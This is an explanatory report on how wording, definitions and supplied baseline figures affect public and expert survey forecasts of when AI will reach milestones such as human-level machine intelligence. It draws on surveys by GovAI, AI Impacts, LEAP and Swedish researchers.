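# How wording and explanations change public forecasts of AI timelines

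## What surveys of AI timelines ask the public, and how people arrive at an answer

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as doing most paid work as well as people do. Researchers collect these forecasts through surveys, asking either what year the milestone will arrive or how likely it is to arrive by a given year. Both AI researchers and members of the public have answered such questions, and reports often compare the two groups' answers.

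Those comparisons have had opposite results. In 2018, Americans gave even odds that machines of roughly human ability would exist by 2026, while AI researchers had given the same odds for 2061, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of its report on US opinion. By contrast, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the public's median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time is 2037, seven years later than the experts' date.

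Opinions may well have changed over those eight years, as chatbots came into everyday use. But the two projects also asked different people about different milestones, and some of each gap could come from the questions. Baobao Zhang, who ran the 2018 survey with Allan Dafoe, acknowledged in an interview with the Future of Life Institute that the question put to researchers had set a higher bar than the one put to the public, which "might have caused some difference", though she still thought the gap was large.

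A few surveys supply most of the evidence. The polling firm YouGov questioned 2,000 American adults for Zhang and Dafoe's survey in June 2018 (Center for the Governance of AI, *Executive summary*). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, polls researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) drew 2,778 of them and repeated the questions from its 2016 and 2022 rounds almost unchanged. The 2016 round produced the expert date of 2061. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and sends out a new survey every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a panel of 339 experts, alongside "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

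LEAP also surveys about 1,400 members of the public. The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, describes them as largely "especially engaged participants in previous research", and the institute reweights their answers to match the US population. Their median implied less AI progress than the experts' median on 71% of the forecasts compared in the announcement.

### The steps of answering

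Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski, in *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000), divide answering a survey question into four steps. The respondent works out what the question means, searches memory for relevant information, forms a judgement from it, and fits that judgement to the available answers. People can go back a step, do two at once or skip one, so the scheme is best treated as a list of places where an answer can change.

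Zhang and Dafoe asked for the probability that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist within 10, 20 and 50 years. They explained the term as machines doing almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human.

A definition acts mainly on the first step. The respondent has to imagine a machine that can do "almost all tasks" and decide whether that includes laying bricks as well as drafting letters. Zhang and Dafoe's definition came with an example, asking the kind of subtle common-sense questions that a travel agent would ask, and an instruction to ignore tasks that law or custom reserves for humans, such as jury service. Someone who skims all this will answer based on the label and what they associate with it. *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports a median US forecast of two years for "artificial general intelligence" and five for "human-level AI", although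 many writers use the two terms for much the same thing.

People next search their memory for something relevant. One person thinks of a chatbot that helped with a tax form last week, another of a film, a third of a self-checkout till that keeps failing. A background fact affects this step by giving everyone something to consider that most would not have thought of. LEAP, for instance, supplies background information with each question and, where it can, a historical value of the quantity respondents are asked to forecast. That value can also affect the third step, since people can start from it and adjust up or down. Definitions can also influence what people recall, since an example about travel agents probably brings office work to mind sooner than nursing.

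Respondents have no set procedure for reaching an answer. They may extend a recent trend, or go by a general feeling that technology always arrives earlier (or later) than promised.

The response format affects the last step, turning a view into an answer. Someone who thinks "probably, but not soon" has to choose between 60% and 80%, or between 2040 and 2060, and their view is too vague to determine which. Some people answer 50% because they cannot choose a number. The format can also affect the earlier steps, because respondents may take the years listed as a hint about which dates the researchers consider sensible.

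Two people can therefore give the same date for unrelated reasons, and readers cannot tell this from the published median. For example, one person might expect very fast progress, while another might think "machine intelligence" means something close to the assistant already on their phone.

### Answers composed on the spot

The four steps matter less for someone who already has an answer, such as a person asked for their date of birth, who can simply recall it. Few lay respondents have a ready answer about AI timelines, partly because researchers often define the milestone specifically for the survey. Even a respondent who has thought a good deal about AI may never have considered that event or estimated its probability.

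Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that polled 2,444 US adults about AI risk in April 2023, warned that the topic was complicated and probably new to most respondents. It said more work was needed to make sure that its questions drew out meaningful attitudes instead of "pseudo-opinions".

In a 1980 experiment, George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area about repealing the "Public Affairs Act" of 1975, which did not exist. About a third of respondents offered an opinion anyway, and far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had one. Rather than answering at random, people seemed to guess what the act might be from its name and then apply their general outlook, such as how far they trusted government. Respondents do know something relevant about AI milestones, unlike the invented act. But the experiment shows that willingness to answer is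 poor evidence of an existing opinion, and that the wording of a question can supply much of the material for a new one.

*Do People Have Economic Expectations?* (Andre, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is with economic forecasts, using a method simple enough to add to any survey. Respondents first give a number, such as the return they expect from the US stock market over the next twelve months. They then say whether they already had a fairly precise expectation before the survey, had a rough one, or formed it only during the survey. The number comes first so that people know what kind of expectation the follow-up question is about.

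In July 2025 the team surveyed 3,017 US households, asking each ten questions drawn at random from a set of thirty. On average, respondents reported having already formed an expectation, even a rough one, 54% of the time. The figure was 90% for whether climate change is happening, 60% for inflation, 35% for economic growth and 30% for the federal funds rate, the interest rate that the US central bank targets. Even among people who said that a variable mattered a lot to them, 37% had formed no expectation about it.

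Self-reports like these may be inaccurate, so Andre and colleagues checked them in several ways. Respondents said they already had an expectation in 97% of cases where nearly everyone should have one (whether their own life will eventually end) and in 8% of cases where hardly anyone should (who will win the Malaysian Super League). In another test, the team had some people read about inflation and answer questions about it, then invited them back a day later to a survey that hid the connection. These people were 22.5 percentage points more likely than the control group to report an earlier inflation expectation. Some respondents will still have claimed an expectation to look informed, so the true share without one is, if anything, larger than the reported share.

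Answers made up on the spot are easier to sway than expectations people already hold. Andre and colleagues gave 2,953 UK households a short explanation of stock returns with a worked example, which used a return of 2% for half of them and 20% for the other half. The example carried no information about the market, yet people who saw the higher figure forecast returns 4.1 percentage points higher on average, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The shift was 2.6 points among people who had an expectation beforehand and 4.9 points among those who did not, which is more than a quarter of the 18-point gap between the two examples. In a further experiment covering several economic questions, the team told respondents that the example figures were random and no guide to the answer. The figures still influenced people without an earlier expectation more than people with one.

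Relevant information had a similar but short-lived effect. When the team told US respondents that professional forecasters expected inflation of 2.7%, people who had no expectation before the survey revised their answers by 0.8 points more than people who had one. Two or three days later, the effect had shrunk by 1.7 points in the first group and by 0.8 points in the second.

Applying these results to AI requires an assumption, because the press covers AI far more than it covers the federal funds rate, and many people have a settled view on whether AI will change their work. But a timeline question is narrower. Respondents must give a date or a probability for an event whose description they have just read. That probably makes it more like a question about economic growth than one about climate change, which people can answer with a yes or no.

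Survey organisers can give people more time and more reason to think. LEAP ties rewards to accuracy, and the median member of its public group spent 29 minutes on each survey, against 44 for experts and 90 for superforecasters. Murphy and colleagues contrast this with the ten to fifteen minutes that the Pew Research Center aims for with a well-known panel. They also looked for signs that careless or confused answers explain why their public expects less progress. Members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies did not expect systematically more or less progress than those who had forecast badly. This counts against carelessness as the main cause, but it does not show that either group had a forecast in mind before LEAP asked for one. Even a careful answer reached in half an hour draws on whatever the questionnaire provides.

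Organisers can also let people decline to answer. Zhang and Dafoe offered "don't know" on almost all their questions. They replaced those answers with the overall mean when computing averages, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A*. This is a common way to handle missing data, and it does not change the average. But a reader who sees only the average cannot tell how many people had no view, which would be useful to know for a question about 2068.

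### What a split ballot can show

It is hard to isolate the effect of wording by comparing polls, because they can differ in other ways too. In January 2023, a Monmouth University poll found that 9% of US adults expected AI to do more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities put the figure at 48%. The Monmouth poll described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made respondents imagine something hostile. It also offered fewer levels of good and harm to choose from, surveyed fewer people (805) and took place earlier. Rethink Priorities said it could not tell what caused the difference.

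A little notation shows why. Let M₁(A) be the average answer in the first poll, which used wording A, and M₂(B) the average in the second, which used wording B. Then

M₁(A) − M₂(B) = [M₁(A) − M₁(B)] + [M₁(B) − M₂(B)].

The wording effect is how much the same people's answers would change if they were asked the question in the other wording. The difference between the two polls' results also reflects everything else that separates them, including who took part and when. Nobody knows how the first poll's respondents would have answered the second poll's wording, so nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from wording.

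A split-ballot experiment isolates the effect of wording by drawing one sample at one time and randomly assigning each respondent to wording A or wording B. Apart from the wording, the two groups differ only by chance, so a gap in their answers larger than chance would produce must come from the wording.

In the classic case, the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, began in 1984 to ask some respondents whether the country spent too much, too little or about the right amount on "welfare", and others an otherwise identical question about "assistance to the poor". Rasinski, who later co-wrote the four-step account, reported in 1989 that in the mid-1980s between 20 and 25% said the country spent too little on welfare, while 63 to 65% said so of assistance to the poor. Coppock and McClellan (2018), in the online appendix to *Validating the Demographic, Political, Psychological,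 and Experimental Results*, list later runs of the experiment, including the 2014 General Social Survey with 2,457 respondents and their own 2016 online version with 1,811. The effect went in the same direction each time.

The result is striking because most people take the two phrases to mean the same kind of policy. Survey designers have to be more careful with AI milestones. If half the sample reads about machines that beat the median worker and the other half about machines that beat every worker, it is reasonable for the second half to give later dates, because that event is harder to reach. Random assignment establishes that the change in text changed the answers, but not whether they should have changed. To find a wording effect in the strict sense, the designer has to keep the event the same and vary only one thing, such as its name, the information around it or the form of the reply.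 Changing two at once brings back a smaller version of the Monmouth problem.

LEAP asks the public and experts the same questions, so a difference in wording cannot explain the gap between their forecasts. The wording may still affect one group more than the other. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects and anchoring among the weaknesses of expert surveys, but people who deal with a subject at work are more likely to have thought about it beforehand. Andre and colleagues found that 81% of German firm managers had an earlier expectation about inflation, against 70% of German households. If AI experts have likewise formed more of their forecasts beforehand, the same wording could shift the public's median by several years and the experts' by much less. A split ballot given to both groups would measure this, since the change in the gap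 between them equals the difference between their two wording effects.

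## What the milestone is called and how it is defined

A timeline question usually includes a name for the milestone followed by an explanation, though some polls have only the name. Respondents already have associations with the name before they read any explanation. Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey included an experiment on what people associate with the usual names, but its questions were about existing technology, not the future.

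### Names without definitions

The researchers randomly assigned each of their 2,000 respondents one of four terms: artificial intelligence (493 people), automation (513), machine learning (508) or robotics (486). Respondents then ticked which of ten technologies they thought used it, or "none of the above". According to *General attitudes toward AI*, by the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the researchers left the terms undefined to see how people already understood them. The table gives the percentages for seven of the ten technologies, from GovAI's *Topline questionnaire*.

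| Technology | AI | Automation | Machine learning | Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual assistants | 63 | 67 | 59 | 45 |
| Google Search | 36 | 52 | 45 | 22 |
| Netflix or Amazon recommendations | 28 | 45 | 38 | 18 |
| Google Translate | 29 | 45 | 33 | 20 |
| Driverless cars and trucks | 56 | 68 | 53 | 60 |
| Industrial robots | 40 | 65 | 37 | 68 |
| Social robots | 64 | 64 | 59 | 62 |

For two of the technologies, the choice of term made a difference of about 30 percentage points. Among people asked about robotics, 68% ticked industrial robots, compared with 37% of those asked about machine learning. Google Search was ticked by 22% of those asked about robotics and 52% of those asked about automation. GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* reports that the differences between terms are unlikely to be due to chance for nine of the ten technologies, even after correcting for running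 ten tests at once. The exception was social robots, which about six in ten people ticked whatever the term.

All ten technologies used AI or machine learning, yet most people asked about AI left out Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook photo tagging and online recommendations. GovAI suggests that many people don't know how these products work, or stop thinking of a technology as AI once it becomes commonplace, which some writers call the "AI effect". Some respondents also rushed. Those who took an unusually short or long time over the survey ticked fewer items, and only 62% of the robotics group ticked "social robots". But carelessness cannot explain the differences between terms, because random assignment spread careless people evenly across the four groups.

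The answers about machine learning and AI were inconsistent. Machine learning is a branch of AI, so anything that uses machine learning also uses AI. Yet 45% of the machine learning group ticked Google Search, compared with 36% of the AI group, and there was a similar gap for online recommendations. GovAI cites a 2017 poll in which only 9% of the British public had heard of machine learning, so most respondents probably went by the everyday meaning of "learning", which seems to fit a search engine that remembers earlier searches. People in Cincinnati similarly guessed at the Public Affairs Act from its name.

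Changing the name does not always change the answer. In another part of the survey, Zhang and Dafoe randomly assigned respondents to read that "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" require careful management. Between 81% and 85% of each group agreed, and the differences could be due to chance. People can agree that a powerful technology needs care without deciding exactly what it includes, but it is harder to forecast when a machine will match people without picturing the machine.

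It is less clear how people's picture of AI affects the date they forecast. A person who thinks of AI as a talking robot may assume that human-level AI needs a body, and so give a later date than someone who thinks of software. Someone who thinks of a voice assistant may feel that the milestone is nearly here. The term experiment does not settle this because it did not collect forecast dates. It also took place before chatbots came into everyday use, so people would probably answer the same question differently now.

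In the Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of US adults, the median forecast was two years until artificial general intelligence and five years until both human-level AI and artificial superintelligence. In *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*, the Sentience Institute interprets these figures to mean that respondents expect AI to become general in its capabilities first.

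Another possible explanation is the wording of the labels. "General" may suggest a program that can handle many kinds of request, which chatbot users have already seen, whereas "human-level" suggests a comparison with a person. The matching medians for human-level AI and superintelligence are also hard to interpret. Superintelligence usually means a machine far more capable than people, so it cannot arrive before human-level AI. The two could arrive together, but only if AI went from one level to the other in no time. Some respondents may expect such a sudden jump. Others may have answered "five years" both times because it is a round number that means "fairly soon".

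Other recent polls describe a milestone in a single sentence. For example, YouGov's daily question *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) is about problems that the best human mathematicians can't solve. It doesn't define AI or specify the type of problem or a deadline. One person could say yes because they expect AI to prove a famous conjecture next year, and another because they think almost anything is possible in a thousand years.

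Pew Research Center (2025) gave all respondents a one-line explanation at the start of its questions on AI. Online respondents read that AI "is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", with recognising speech or pictures as examples. Eileen Yam of Pew told the 80,000 Hours podcast that she keeps jargon out of survey questions if many respondents would find it hard to follow. But in timeline surveys, short, plain wording leaves respondents to fill in the details that determine how demanding the milestone is.

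### Three definitions of a human-level machine

Three definitions matter most for comparing the public with AI researchers. Zhang and Dafoe used two of them. In a pilot survey in July 2017, they gave workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, a definition of "human-level AI". In 2018, they gave the public a different definition and called the milestone high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The third definition comes from the AI Impacts surveys of researchers, which also call the milestone HLMI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) prints the version that researchers saw in 2022 and 2023.

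| | Public, 2018 | Pilot, 2017 | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | High-level machine intelligence | Human-level AI | High-level machine intelligence |
| Which tasks | Almost all that are economically relevant today | Tasks and decisions, with no amount stated | Every task |
| Compared with whom | The median human at each task | The average human | Human workers |
| How well | Better | As successfully | Better and more cheaply |
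| What to ignore | Tasks that law or custom reserves for humans | Nothing stated | Advantages that come from being human |

The researchers' definition is the strictest. It allows no exceptions, requires the machines to be cheaper as well as better, and specifies that they be "unaided", which rules out systems that need a person's help. It is more lenient in one respect. The researchers told respondents to think about "feasibility, not adoption", so the machines only have to be possible, whereas Zhang and Dafoe asked whether they would exist.

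The comparison with the "median human" sets a lower bar than it may appear to. Most people cannot perform surgery, fly an airliner or translate Finnish. Read literally, the 2018 definition only requires a machine to perform surgery better than a typical member of the public. The researchers' version compares machines with human workers, so the machine has to outperform surgeons. Some respondents in 2018 probably pictured a typical surgeon too, which would put their milestone closer to the researchers'.

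### Whether stricter milestones get later dates

Whatever people believe about AI, their forecasts should follow one rule. Suppose that milestone A is stricter than milestone B, meaning that A cannot happen unless B has happened too. If T_A and T_B are the times at which they happen, then for any date t,

P(T_A ≤ t) ≤ P(T_B ≤ t).

The stricter milestone, A, cannot be more probable than B by the same date, so A cannot reach a 50% chance in an earlier year than B. If every respondent follows this rule, the group's average and median answers do too. The same holds for two randomly assigned groups, apart from chance differences. It need not hold for two surveys of different people, who may disagree about AI.

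Zhang and Dafoe's two public surveys appear to go against the rule that stricter definitions get lower probabilities. HLMI, which requires machines to beat people and not merely match them, looks stricter than the pilot's "human-level AI", but it got higher probabilities. According to the Center for the Governance of AI, the median respondent in 2018 gave HLMI a 54% chance within 10 years, 70% within 20 and 88% within 50. The pilot's medians were 44%, 62% and 83%.

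The ten-year difference is smaller than it looks. Respondents in 2018 chose between ranges of probability, which Zhang and Dafoe converted to single numbers, such as 50% for "40–60%" and 70% for "60–80%". The ten-year median of 54% is not one of these numbers. The published percentages imply that it is the average the researchers filled in for the 13% of respondents who answered "don't know", a group that includes the median respondent. Without this group, the ten-year median is 50%, and the medians at 20 and 50 years do not change.

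The two surveys also asked about slightly different years. Ten years ahead meant 2027 in the pilot and 2028 in the main survey. The pilot's median rose by 18 points between 2027 and 2037, so an extra year is worth about two points. Together, these adjustments reduce the ten-year difference from 10 points to about 4. (The pilot's own medians may include a similar treatment of "don't know" answers, which would change the sum again.)

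Differences between the samples could easily account for the rest. YouGov's 2018 respondents represented the adult population, while the pilot's worked on Mechanical Turk and probably spent more time online than most people. Respondents may also have thought the pilot's milestone was harder to reach, despite its looser text. A computer with "the intelligence of an average human being" might suggest one that has conversations, makes friends and understands jokes. Doing economically relevant tasks sounds more like something a machine could manage.

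So these figures do not show that lay respondents are inconsistent. But they are also no evidence that HLMI's stricter wording, such as "better than" and "almost all", led people to give lower probabilities.

### Whether definitions explain the lay-expert gap

Zhang and Dafoe doubted that their looser definition could explain why the public gave the milestone even odds by 2026 and AI researchers only by 2061. They thought the gap was larger than people's views about these different levels of intelligence could reasonably produce. They also reported similar results from the 2017 pilot, which used the researchers' definition.

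The pilot cannot support this claim if the text in the report is what respondents saw. The Center for the Governance of AI summarises the researchers' milestone as machines being better than all humans at all tasks. The pilot text describes programs that complete tasks "as successfully as the average human can". It does not mention doing better than people, covering every task or costing less. Perhaps the report prints the wrong passage. As published, though, the evidence shows only that two groups of Americans gave early dates for two fairly undemanding milestones. We don't know what they would have said about the strict one.

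The 35-year gap between the public and the researchers is not obviously too large for wording to produce, either. In the 2016 survey that produced the date of 2061, researchers also forecast when machines could do every occupation, and their date was 2136. The two milestones sound nearly the same, yet the dates are 75 years apart, more than double the gap between the public and the researchers.

A later survey supports Zhang and Dafoe's conclusion better than the pilot does. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that in 2019, 289 machine learning researchers forecast "human-level machine intelligence" under a looser definition than in the 2016 survey. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2060, almost the same year as in the 2016 survey. Loosening the definition does not seem to have brought the researchers' date forward, although three years had passed and the sample was different.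 A looser definition therefore probably does not explain the public's date of 2026.

In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, the 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering also answered the same HLMI question as everyone else. Their median probabilities of HLMI were 50% within 10 years, 70% within 20 and 73% within 50, compared with 54%, 70% and 88% for people without such a degree. Background therefore made some difference to the 50-year forecasts that the definition cannot explain. Even so, these graduates expected HLMI much sooner than AI researchers did, perhaps because an engineering degree is very different from a career in AI research, or because they too were judging an easier milestone.

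Zhang and Dafoe may well be right that most of the gap is real. Showing some of the 2018 respondents the researchers' definition word for word would have tested this directly.

### Swedish answers about jobs and superintelligence

Asking the same people about two milestones avoids the problem of different samples. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults to take a survey between June and October 2024. A quarter of them, 1,026 people, completed it online or on paper. Respondents said whether AI would lead to each of six developments and, if they said yes, chose a time bracket.

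Only 28.4% of respondents expected AI to produce computers or robots that could match people at "all types of jobs", but 33.9% expected superintelligent machines that humans could no longer control. If a superintelligent machine can do anything a person can do, these answers are inconsistent, because more people expected the stricter milestone than the looser one. At least 5.5% of respondents must have said yes to superintelligence and no to machines that can do all jobs. The share is that low only if everyone who said yes to the jobs question also said yes to superintelligence, so it could be much higher.

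Adding up the time brackets shows where the conflict arises. The table gives the percentage of respondents who expected each development within a given time.

| Expected within | Machines that can do all jobs | Uncontrollable superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 13.1 | 9.5 |
| 15 years | 19.8 | 17.1 |
| 20 years | 22.9 | 23.2 |
| Ever | 28.3 | 34.0 |

Fewer Swedes expected superintelligence than machines that can do all jobs within the next 15 years, which is the logical order. The percentages are nearly equal at 20 years. More Swedes expected superintelligence eventually, almost entirely because 10.8% expected it in more than 20 years, compared with 5.4% for machines that can do all jobs. More of them ruled out machines that can do all jobs than ruled out superintelligence, but they did not on the whole expect superintelligence sooner.

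There are sensible reasons to do so. "All types of jobs" includes priests, foster parents and hairdressers, and a respondent who can think of one job that a machine will never do as well has good grounds for saying no. In their definitions, Zhang and Dafoe and AI Impacts told respondents to disregard at least some work of this kind, but the Swedish question had no such instruction. A machine also does not need to be good at every job to escape human control. A respondent might imagine a system that is very good at breaking into computers and manipulating people but could not look after a baby. On that reading, neither milestone implies the other, so the rule does not apply.

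Other answers in the survey suggest that the superintelligence question also measured general worry about AI. Fors Connolly and colleagues statistically sorted respondents into three groups by their patterns of answers. In the group they call ambivalent (42% of the sample), an estimated 65% expected uncontrollable superintelligence, about 70% expected a very large rise in unemployment, and 69% expected a very large deterioration of democracy. In the optimistic group (47% of the sample), the figures were 11%, 21% and 14%. People who thought AI would go badly in one way tended to think it would go badly in others, so some may have said yes to superintelligence partly out of distrust. The jobs question describes something that could be good or bad, so a worried person has less reason to say yes to it.

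The Swedish result could therefore reflect a reasonable reading of the two questions or a mixture of forecasting and feeling. Asking respondents to explain their answers would have helped to tell these apart, but the survey did not do so. The paper's abstract reports the 28.4% as the share who expect artificial general intelligence, but the question did not use that term. Comparing the figure with a poll that asks about "AGI" by name would therefore mean comparing answers to two different questions.

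### Tasks and occupations in the surveys of researchers

AI researchers' forecasts have the same logical problem. Besides HLMI, the AI Impacts surveys ask about the "full automation of labour", which means that for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. HLMI requires the same for every task. If occupations consist of tasks, full automation of labour is possible once HLMI is reached, so its forecast date should be no later than HLMI's.

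Researchers' forecasts put full automation of labour much later than HLMI in all three surveys. In 2023, the combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation of labour a 50% chance by 2116, a difference of 69 years. The difference was 75 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022. It is much smaller at lower probabilities. The 2023 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance by 2037, a difference of ten years.

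In 2023, 1,714 researchers answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the one about full automation. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what caused the gap between the two forecasts. If both names refer to the same event, the gap is a wording effect. But the questions differed in more than whether they mentioned tasks or occupations, and the paper's preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) lists several other possible causes.

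One difference is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption. Researchers who expected a war or another disaster to interrupt progress could have allowed for it only in their answer to the other question. The logical rule does not apply when only one question includes such an assumption. But for the assumption to explain the 69-year gap by itself, respondents would have to have considered a major disruption quite likely.

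The order of the questions seems a more likely explanation. Before forecasting full automation, respondents predicted when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable and predicted when that would happen. After that, they could hardly give an earlier date for all occupations. The HLMI question did not ask respondents to think of the hardest task.

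Respondents may also have thought of occupations as physical work and of tasks as things a computer does. The jobs they named as likely to come last give this only limited support, since many researchers were evidently thinking of desk jobs. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77. Healthcare practitioners, many of whom work with their hands, had 56, and management had 49.

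Finally, some respondents may have misread the question and forecast when employers would actually replace people, although both questions told them to consider only what was feasible. An occupation, unlike a task, brings to mind employers, unions and customers, who can delay a change.

A rougher estimate from the 2023 survey is much closer to the HLMI forecast than to the one for full automation of labour. Researchers said how far their own area of AI had moved towards human-level performance since they began working in it. Grace and colleagues extended these rates into the future, and the median projection reached human level in 19 years. The direct forecasts were 24 years for HLMI and 93 for full automation of labour. The projection covers single areas of AI and assumes a constant pace, so it can't confirm the HLMI forecast, but it suggests that the occupation question produces unusually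 late dates.

Fors Connolly and colleagues note that their Swedish question about "all types of jobs" resembles full automation of labour more than HLMI, and say this wording may have made respondents more sceptical. The Swedish survey did not first ask about surgeons or the last job to go, so any effect of the wording did not depend on those questions. Testing for such an effect would require asking other Swedes, chosen at random, about "all tasks".

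### The test that nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have asked the public a timeline question and defined the milestone for only a random half of the respondents. Nor does anyone seem to have randomly assigned members of the public to a strict or a loose definition. The evidence on definitions and public timelines therefore comes from comparisons in which something else changed too, and nobody can yet say how many years a definition adds to a forecast or takes away. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, an overview of polling, describes AI as "a varied and shifting concept" and warns that results depend heavily on how a question is framed.

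Zhang and Dafoe's data could provide a partial answer. Earlier in the 2018 questionnaire, they gave everyone a short definition of AI followed by five current uses drawn at random from a list of fourteen. Some people read that AI diagnoses skin cancer and helps with legal research, while others read that it blocks spam and plays computer games. Since the draw was random, comparing their later HLMI forecasts would show whether more impressive examples make human-level machines seem closer. It would not show how the definition of HLMI affected forecasts, because all 2,000 respondents saw the same one.

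## Background facts, current figures and arguments added to a question

Zhang and Dafoe's randomly drawn examples of AI described what AI could already do, not what the milestone meant. Many timeline questions include similar background, such as a fact about today's systems, a recent figure or an argument for expecting fast progress. This background doesn't change which event respondents are forecasting, but it gives them information or arguments about when it will happen, so it can change the forecasts of people who already understood the question.

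### Learning, anchoring and taking a hint

Suppose respondents forecast what share of a set of hard maths problems AI will solve by 2030, after reading in the question that the best system today solves 19%. One respondent had assumed that computers could already do any maths, so she lowers her forecast. The survey's designers hope that respondents will learn from the figure in this way.

Another respondent doesn't know how to interpret the 19% figure, but he starts from it, adds a bit and says 30%. If the question had mentioned 40%, he would have said 50%. This is anchoring, as with the example stock returns in Andre and colleagues' experiment.

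A third respondent wonders why the researchers mentioned the figure and infers that they expect rapid progress. She gives a high number, either because she assumes they know better or because she wants to be helpful. Researchers call the second motive's influence on answers an experimenter demand effect.

Learning, anchoring and taking the figure as a hint can all happen in the same person at once, and researchers cannot tell from the final number which did. But changes in the survey should affect them differently. Learning depends on whether the figure is relevant and the source credible, and it should last for as long as people remember the fact. Anchoring can work even with irrelevant numbers, and it tends to fade quickly. The effect of a hint depends on what respondents think the researchers want or know.

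Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart (2023), in *Designing Information Provision Experiments*, review economists' work on how supplied facts change beliefs. They judge that demand effects, in which respondents give the answer they think researchers want, are fairly small in online surveys on some subjects but may be larger on sensitive ones. In some of the experiments they cite, researchers told respondents which answer they expected, and the answers moved only moderately. Few people have a personal stake in whether a machine passes some test in 2035 or 2045, so demand effects are probably a minor problem in surveys about AI timelines. Respondents with no view may still take a displayed figure as a hint from people who know more.

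### What LEAP respondents see

LEAP gives all its groups the same background text, past values and resolution criteria, which are the written rules for deciding what happened. Murphy and colleagues print the full text of one question from LEAP's first survey, in 2025. Respondents predict the highest score that any AI model will have achieved by the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031 on FrontierMath, a collection of hundreds of original maths problems.

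In the background text, respondents read that the problems are unpublished, that they usually take expert mathematicians hours or days, and that guessing succeeds less than 1% of the time. They then read the baseline value of 19%, the share of problems solved in April 2025 by the best-performing model, OpenAI's o4-mini.

A breakdown by difficulty follows. A quarter of the problems are at the level of a top undergraduate or a maths olympiad, half need graduate training, and a quarter need a specialist. A slightly earlier model, o3-mini, had solved 15.6%, 6.8% and 5.8% of these groups respectively, or about 9% of all the problems. A careful reader could notice that the best score was about double o3-mini's, but someone skimming would probably remember only the 19%.

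The resolution criteria name Epoch AI, the research organisation that develops the benchmark, as the source of the score. If Epoch AI publishes no credible result, the Forecasting Research Institute decides with help from at least three outside experts. The rules also cover changes to the problems, models trained on the problems, and the possibility that testing stops because models score above 90%. These details are meant to make scoring fair, but they can also tell respondents that the organisers consider a score above 90% possible, which some would never have thought of themselves.

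Respondents enter their forecasts in text boxes or drag points on a chart of the quantity over time. If the chart shows the past values leading up to the forecast, respondents can't easily ignore them.

Few members of the public could have said anything useful about FrontierMath without this text. But such text does not guarantee that everyone understands a question the same way. In its third survey, LEAP asked how much of their lesson time American schoolchildren would spend using AI tutoring or teaching tools. Although LEAP vets its questions extensively, forecasters interpreted this one in opposite ways, so Murphy and colleagues left the answers out of their analysis.

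The same text also gives some people more new information than others. An expert on AI evaluation may already have known the 19% FrontierMath score, so it should hardly affect their forecast. Most of the public had probably never seen a FrontierMath score before.

### A baseline value that doubled

Respondents to the third survey also forecast what percentage of US work hours generative AI, which produces text or images on request, would assist in future years. They saw a baseline of 2%, taken from an early version of a study of AI use at work.

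VentureBeat's *Generative AI adoption surpasses early PC and internet usage, study finds* reported that study's first estimate as 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. LEAP's 2% is the midpoint of this range and probably came from it. In February 2025, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) revised *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* and raised the range to 1% to 5%. A later version gave 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues use its midpoint, 4.1%, as the baseline when they report LEAP's results.

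People therefore saw the 2% figure when they made their forecasts, but readers now see those forecasts next to the revised figure of 4.1%. The experts' median forecast for 2030 was 18%, nine times the original figure but only about four times the revised one. The public's median was 10%.

Their answers if they had seen 4.1% would depend on how they used the figure. Some people may have ignored it and given a level they already had in mind. Others may have added percentage points to it or estimated how many times larger it would get. The table shows what the medians would have been if everyone in both groups had used the same method.

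| Use of the baseline | Experts' median | Public's median | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored it | 18% | 10% | 8 points |
| Added points to it | 20.1% | 12.1% | 8 points |
| Multiplied it | 36.9% | 20.5% | 16.4 points |

These are calculations, not survey results, and real respondents surely used a mixture of methods. But the calculations show that one out-of-date number could have halved both groups' forecasts, and the gap between them, even if everyone answered carefully.

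The experts' short-term forecasts suggest that the baseline on the screen had some influence. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a prediction-market page that reproduces LEAP's results, lists their forecasts as 4% for 2025 and 8% for 2027. The 2025 forecast is twice the baseline on the screen but slightly below the revised estimate of 4.1% for November 2024. Experts who expected rapid growth would be unlikely to choose 4% for 2025 if they believed the share was already higher. The evidence is weak, because the revised range is wide and 4% lies well inside it. It is weaker still for 2030, since a forecast for a more distant year leaves more room for people's own views about AI.

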